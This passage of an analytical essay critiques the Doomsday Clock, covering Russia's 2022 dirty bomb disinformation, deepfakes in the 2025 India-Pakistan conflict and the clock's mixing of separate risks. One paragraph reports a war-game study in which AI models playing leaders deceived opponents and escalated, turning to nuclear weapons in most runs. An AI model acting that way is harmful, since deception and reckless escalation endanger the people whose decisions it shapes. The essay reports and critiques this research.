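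Given these objections, a nuclear launch in direct response to a deepfake seems very unlikely, but a mistaken alert or deployment is much harder to rule out.

### Russia's "dirty bomb" claims

The issue's real case dates from October 23, 2022, when the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that Ukraine was preparing to use a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. According to Antelava in *Russia's disinformation dirty bomb and spy dramas in the Arctic*, the agency cited "credible sources in various countries." Russia was losing ground at the time, and some 25,000 of its soldiers risked being trapped on the west bank of the Dnipro River near Kherson.

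According to another newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Sinovets argues that the world came very close to a second Cuban missile crisis. By this account, Putin was preparing an excuse to use a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Drollette adds that the aim was to intimidate Ukraine and its allies so that Russian troops could escape.

Drollette also writes that, according to Sinovets, Putin promoted the story with "deepfakes and other disinformation." The record contains little evidence of deepfakes. Neither the Bulletin's newsletter summary of the article nor *Six Days in October*, a day-by-day chronology from CSIS, a Washington research institute, mentions any. The chronology describes phone calls, a letter to the United Nations, military briefings and speeches. Hennigan (2022) reported in Time that the Kremlin offered no evidence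 when it made the allegation. According to Slovenia's government, one photograph that Russian officials circulated was a 2010 picture from the Slovenian radioactive waste agency. Earlier Russian material was just as crude. *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes a February 2022 newspaper article that inferred a planned disaster from Ukraine's request for protective clothing and gloves.

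The story reached senior officials without new technology. On the first day, Russia's defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts about it, using the channels that are supposed to clear up misunderstandings. The American, British and French governments quickly rejected the claim in a joint statement. American officials had been watching for themselves, so the three governments did not have to take Russia's word or Ukraine's. A senior US military official said the allegations were false and that the military monitored the matter "very closely on a daily basis," The Washington Times (2022) reported. At the Security Council meeting that Russia requested, Britain's representative called the discussion a waste of time, according to Detector Media. International inspectors then visited three sites in Ukraine and found no sign of undeclared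 nuclear activity.

The false claim reached leaders easily, but checking discredited it. That is only partly reassuring about deepfakes. Building a dirty bomb takes time and leaves traces, so Western governments could check the story over several days. They would have far less time to check a video of an attack supposedly under way.

American officials were frightened anyway, because they didn't know why Russia was telling the story. When asked whether Russia was preparing to stage an attack and blame it on Ukraine, President Biden answered, "I don't know." Others at the time thought the campaign was less dangerous. Clark (2022), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 23*, thought Russia probably wanted to pressure Ukraine into concessions and intimidate NATO. Analysts in AFP's *Analysts say Moscow's 'dirty bomb' claims just a diversion* (2022) suspected that Russia was trying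 to stoke fear or simply create a distraction.

CSIS considers five explanations: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, sincere belief, an attempt to rally Russians, and distraction. It finds that the evidence fits preparation for nuclear use and sincere belief fairly well. It thinks a veiled threat is less likely, since Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movements of its nuclear forces. That counts somewhat against Sinovets's view that intimidation was a main purpose. The possibility of sincere belief also matters for Lin's argument, because if Russian leaders had fallen for bad intelligence, the deceived government would have been the one making nuclear threats.

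The urgent warnings stopped on October 28, although Russia's ambassador in Washington was still repeating the dirty bomb claim on November 8, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated*. On November 11, Russia announced that its forces had completed their withdrawal from Kherson city. The United States had responded almost entirely with public statements and private diplomacy, including encouraging India and China to speak out against nuclear use. CSIS credits the United States with avoiding bomber patrols and other shows of force that Russia might have misread.

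The peaceful ending of the 2022 case is weak evidence of how such campaigns usually end. In February 2026 Russia made a similar claim, accusing France and Britain of considering giving Ukraine nuclear weapons, and the governments concerned quickly rejected it, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026). Even if a quarter of such campaigns led to escalation, two in a row would end peacefully more than half the time. The 2022 case shows that independent intelligence and a patient response can contain a nuclear falsehood, but not how often governments will have both.

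### The 2025 India-Pakistan conflict and a war game

India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for four days in May 2025. During the fighting, some Indian news outlets reported as real a deepfake of a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in the Senate by quoting a British newspaper's front page. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn then showed that the page was fake. There is no good evidence that either fake changed a military decision, and Dar's speech came too late to affect the fighting.

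History offers few cases, so experiments could help. Ideally, researchers would have experienced officials play out the same crisis many times, show a forged video to half the groups, and compare how far each group escalated. A King's College London study from early 2026 ran a related test with AI models instead of people. The researchers had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis, with intelligence assessments and a range of escalation options. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, all three models deceived their opponents and escalated under pressure, and none chose accommodation. The AI Frontiers essay reports that the models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations.

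The game did include one source of misunderstanding. It sometimes made a player's action more aggressive than the player had chosen, and the opponent saw the action without knowing that it was an accident. But *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that these accidents could only escalate the conflict and happened only after the game had crossed a nuclear threshold. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a misunderstanding would start a nuclear crisis. It also involved no forged evidence, and a language model's choices are a poor guide to what a frightened president would do.

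## Whether one clock can measure separate risks

Critics of the Doomsday Clock usually complain that it combines dangers with little in common, by which they generally mean nuclear war and climate change. Most published criticism does not mention disinformation, but the complaint applies even more to it, because disinformation resembles nuclear war less than climate change does.

### Sudden and slow dangers

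Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* in 2023 that midnight suggests an abrupt end, which roughly fits nuclear war but not climate change. He described climate change as a "slow disaster" that makes the world harder to live in over decades, with no single moment when it ends the world. The Breakthrough Institute's *Risk and Time in the Anthropocene* (2016) summarizes an essay by Will Boisvert, who thought two minutes to midnight was a fair metaphor for a nuclear holocaust but "meaningless" for changes that take centuries.

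Neither argument is about false information, though Wellerstein mentions misinformation in passing as a possible cause of a nuclear accident. *What Is Doomsday Clock Really Counting* (2020) comes a little closer, because it lists cyberwarfare among the "more prosaic risks" that lack the immediacy of nuclear war. Midnight is hard to define for an information ecosystem, because a society could lose its ability to agree on facts so gradually that nobody noticed the moment of failure.

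Critics also object that the dangers differ in size. The environmental writer Mark Lynas argues in The Wall Street Journal's *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025) that a nuclear war could kill most of the world's population within a few years, while no conceivable warming could. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a climate physicist on the board, told Duncombe of the science magazine Eos that the most severe climate outcomes could do at least as much harm as an all-out nuclear war. Both could be right, since Lynas is considering a few years and Pierrehumbert presumably a much longer period.

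Risks that develop at different speeds can still be combined into one figure. A life insurer estimates how likely a customer is to die within a set period, whether from a car crash or from heart disease that takes decades to develop. The board could likewise estimate how likely civilization is to collapse within ten years, or within a hundred. Climate change would matter little over ten years but a good deal over a hundred. But the board doesn't specify a period, so its members may not all be answering the same question.

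Even a well-defined total can hide opposite changes in the risks it combines. Suppose a panel puts the yearly chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war at 1%, and the chance that someone uses AI to design an equally destructive pathogen at 0.2%. The combined chance is about 1.2%. The next year Washington and Moscow take most of their missiles off alert, and the nuclear figure falls to 0.6%. New AI models also make pathogens much easier to design, and the pathogen figure triples to 0.6%. The total is still about 1.2%, so the panel doesn't move its clock, and neither arms controllers nor biosecurity officials can tell from it that the risk they work on has changed. The board did something similar in 2021, when it let Joe Biden's election offset bad trends in three areas.

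Kennette Benedict answered the general complaint in *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), an FAQ from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It compares the Bulletin to a doctor who looks at lab tests and x-rays, talks with the patient and then comes to a judgment. The comparison describes expert judgment fairly and explains why the board needs no formula. But unlike a diagnosis, "85 seconds" doesn't identify the problem, so a reader has to open the Clock statement, which has separate sections on each danger, to find out what has become worse. Pierrehumbert told Duncombe that "there isn't a strict weighting" of the threats and that blending them raises difficult issues.

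The Bulletin also encourages people to take the time more literally than its FAQ suggests. Its *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* calls the Clock a "universally recognized indicator" of the world's vulnerability, which sounds like a measurement. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* complained of "faux precision." A critic at UnHerd took the 1998 move, from 14 minutes to nine, to mean that the world had become over a third more dangerous. The Bulletin never claimed that, but people tend to do arithmetic with numbers they are given.

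Some critics think the Clock is too mild. In Fair Observer's *Moving From a Doomsday Clock to a Peace Clock* (2025), the antiwar group CODEPINK asks whether the Bulletin is normalizing existential danger by moving the hand only one second in two years. Wellerstein sees the small moves as a trap, because a board that keeps moving the hand forward will run out of time and could end up counting milliseconds. CODEPINK proposes a clock that counts down to nuclear disarmament, which would measure progress towards a single goal but leave out disinformation.

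### The Cuban missile crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight, where it had been since 1960. President Kennedy later said the odds of all-out war at the height of the crisis had been "somewhere between one out of three, and even." He did not know how close one Soviet submarine had come to starting it. *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (Chivers, 2020) describes how American ships dropped warning charges around the submarine B-59, which was too deep to pick up radio, so its crew could not tell whether war had begun. The captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and the political officer agreed. On the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and persuaded them to surface. The Bulletin next set the Clock in 1963, when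 it moved the hand further from midnight, to 12 minutes.

The psychologist Steven Pinker uses the Cuban missile crisis against the Clock in *Enlightenment Now*, pointing out that the hand was further from midnight in 1962 than in the "far calmer 2007." Benedict replies in the FAQ that the crisis lasted only ten days and that too little was known at the time, and justifies the 1963 move by citing the hotline and the test ban treaty that followed. *Deja Vu and Nuclear Roulette* (Wargowski, 2022) collects the magazine's first editorials about the crisis, which appeared between December 1962 and February 1963. Even Chivers, who is otherwise scathing, accepts that events moved too quickly for the Clock.

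Eugene Rabinowitch, who set the Clock in those years, gave the more basic answer that it was "not a gauge to register the ups and downs of the international power struggle" and should reflect lasting changes in the level of danger. In the Wired article *Is It Time to Call Time on the Doomsday Clock?*, Pierrehumbert similarly explains that the time concerns underlying risks that could take decades to play out, rather than the chance of nuclear war this year.

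That explains the clock's setting in October 1962 but not in the two years before it. The lack of a hotline and the practice of sending nuclear torpedoes to sea were part of the underlying danger, so Rabinowitch presumably set the hand too far from midnight. One near miss doesn't prove this, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but a clock that measures lasting danger should have been closer to midnight before the closest call of the Cold War than it was in 2007. The 1963 move is easier to defend, because the two governments had made a repeat less likely.

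A crisis set off by a deepfake could also begin and end between two settings of the clock. The board could account for it only in advance, by judging that leaders had become easier to fool.

Chivers complains more broadly that comparing today's problems with the first hydrogen bombs "is not scientific risk assessment: this is PR." Daniel Holz, the board's chair, would probably accept part of this, since he told Country & Town House's *85 Seconds To Midnight* that the Clock's purpose is "to start a global conversation" about existential threats. The philosopher Émile P. Torres defends the Clock on similar grounds in Salon's *The Doomsday Clock is an imperfect metaphor*, conceding that climate change is unlikely to cause human extinction but arguing that the nuclear danger justifies the alarm.

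If the Clock is a warning, it matters whether warnings work. Steven Pinker worries about a "drumbeat of doom" in a passage that *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes and disputes. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey links the two attitudes but can't show that warnings caused either. *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018), which Scientific American reprinted from The Conversation, similarly argues that a ticking clock encourages fatalism, but it doesn't measure the effect.

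### Multipliers and shared causes

Listing a threat multiplier such as disinformation beside nuclear war may make the total risk look larger than it is. A doctor counts smoking towards a patient's risk of heart disease and cancer, but doesn't count it as a third disease. Critics have mostly questioned whether climate change belongs beside nuclear war, and have paid little attention to how the board counts disinformation.

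The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement* avoided the problem by naming only nuclear war and climate change as existential dangers. The board could fix the looser lists in some later statements by separating the disasters it fears from the conditions that make them more likely.

The Bulletin argues that the risks should be judged together because they interact. For example, Benedict's FAQ suggests that building more nuclear power stations to cut carbon emissions could spread the materials for weapons, and that water shortages in a hotter world could lead to wars that turn nuclear. Benedict compares asking which threat is greater to arguing in a burning house about whether smoke or a falling timber is the better way to die. The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight* calls AI a possible "vulnerability multiplier" because democracies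 flooded with disinformation might struggle to cope with other catastrophes.

The risks interact, which is a good reason for nuclear, climate and information experts to sit on one panel. A nuclear specialist working alone might overlook how a forged video could affect a crisis. But that doesn't mean the panel has to publish a single number. Doctors consider how a patient's illnesses affect each other and still report blood pressure and blood sugar separately.

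A better argument for a single number is that the risks share a cause. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), the board said it moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight because "hard-won global understandings" were collapsing, along with the cooperation needed to reduce every danger on its list. If the great powers stop cooperating, nuclear, biological and AI risks may rise together, and one clock could track the change reasonably well. The clock would then mostly reflect the board's opinion of how governments are behaving, which is what its political critics dislike.

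### Partisanship and two kinds of falsehood

Patty-Jane Geller called the Clock an "advocacy tool" in The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020). North Korea tested two nuclear weapons in 2016, while Barack Obama was president, and the Bulletin did not move the Clock. Geller objected that the Bulletin then cited President Trump's lack of progress with North Korea in 2020, when the country had not tested a nuclear weapon for over two years. Anne Hendershott repeats the comparison in The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026), and adds that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites should have moved the hand back.

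The North Korean comparison is weaker than it looks because the second test of 2016 took place in September, and the board moved the hand at its next setting, in January 2017. The reasons for that move give critics a better example. Drollette (2017), in *Thanks to Trump, the Doomsday Clock Advances Toward Midnight*, describes an op-ed in which two of the Bulletin's own experts, Lawrence Krauss and David Titley, noted that the board had never before moved the Clock largely because of one person's statements. Krauss, who chaired the Board of Sponsors, still defended the Clock as a symbol in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* in 2018. Two years later, after leaving the post, Krauss wrote that it was time to retire the Clock.

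Benedict's 2015 FAQ says that the survival of the species is not a partisan matter and that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight as often under Republican presidents as under Democrats. In fact, six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republican presidents, the last in 1991. Since the FAQ, the board has moved the hand six times, always toward midnight, and Trump was in office for five of those moves. This might reflect bias or a real worsening under Trump, and six moves are too few to tell the two apart.

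Geller and Hendershott don't discuss disinformation, although the board's writing on it would best support their argument. The board wrote in the technology section of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) that the United States has a president who "personally participates in distributing fake information," citing the AI-made medbed videos. It added that people once banned from social media platforms for spreading disinformation now hold political power and use it to pursue their enemies. Two sentences later, the board discusses Russian and Chinese deepfakes.

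A president promoting a miracle cure to voters is quite different from a state deceiving a nuclear-armed rival. The medbed videos can damage health policy and public trust, and the remedies are mostly domestic, such as elections, courts and a competent press. Forged evidence of a missile strike could mislead a foreign government within hours. The remedies there are independent intelligence, direct contact between the two militaries and more time to decide. The board uses the same term for both, so a reader who thinks the complaint about Trump is partisan may also dismiss the warning about nuclear crises.

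The board could hardly have left Trump out, though, because he did share the videos and an American president can order a nuclear strike alone. People who worry about false information reaching the top of a nuclear command can reasonably discuss a leader who shares fakes, whether or not he believes them. The board's case would be stronger if it made that connection, but it presents the videos only as a sign of the general decay in public information.

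Jonah Goldberg comes closest to making a political criticism about information warfare. In The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever*, written after the 2023 setting, Goldberg argues that the Bulletin handed Russia a propaganda victory. Moscow was threatening nuclear use to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and the Bulletin lent those threats scientific credibility by moving the Clock and publishing its warning in Russian. The Kremlin then expressed alarm and blamed the United States and NATO. The objection is too broad, because it would count against any honest warning about nuclear war while somebody is making nuclear threats. But Russia's 2022 dirty bomb story may well have been meant to frighten people, and such a campaign benefits whenever a respected source sounds frightened.

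### Whether the fear of AI in nuclear decisions is misplaced

The June 2026 AI Frontiers essay cited earlier on deepfakes and hurried leaders mainly argues that researchers worry too much about AI launching nuclear weapons. There is no data for training a system to fight a nuclear war, and an enemy could try to manipulate the system's inputs. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Above all, the essay argues, politicians don't give away their most important decision. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

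The essay uses the Clock to show how far the fear has spread, stating that worry about "the incorporation of AI into nuclear decision-making" led the Bulletin to move the hand to 85 seconds to midnight. That is wrong, or at least badly overstated, because the board's stated reason was a failure of leadership across many dangers. The quoted words appear in *'The odds are not in our favour'*, a Guardian article about the people who set the Clock, published in May 2026, several months after the hand was moved.

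The essay also addresses a slightly different fear from the board's. In 2026 the board worried mainly about AI in the systems that advise human commanders. The essay replies that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgment. That is probably true, but software that selects and summarizes the evidence can shape their judgment before any disagreement arises.

The essay still supports the board's concern about disinformation. It lists misperception, arms racing and faster weapons as three ways AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. It also reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and promoted them online. If the essay is right, the board should move some of its attention from command systems to false information, but its main recommendations of 2026 did the opposite.
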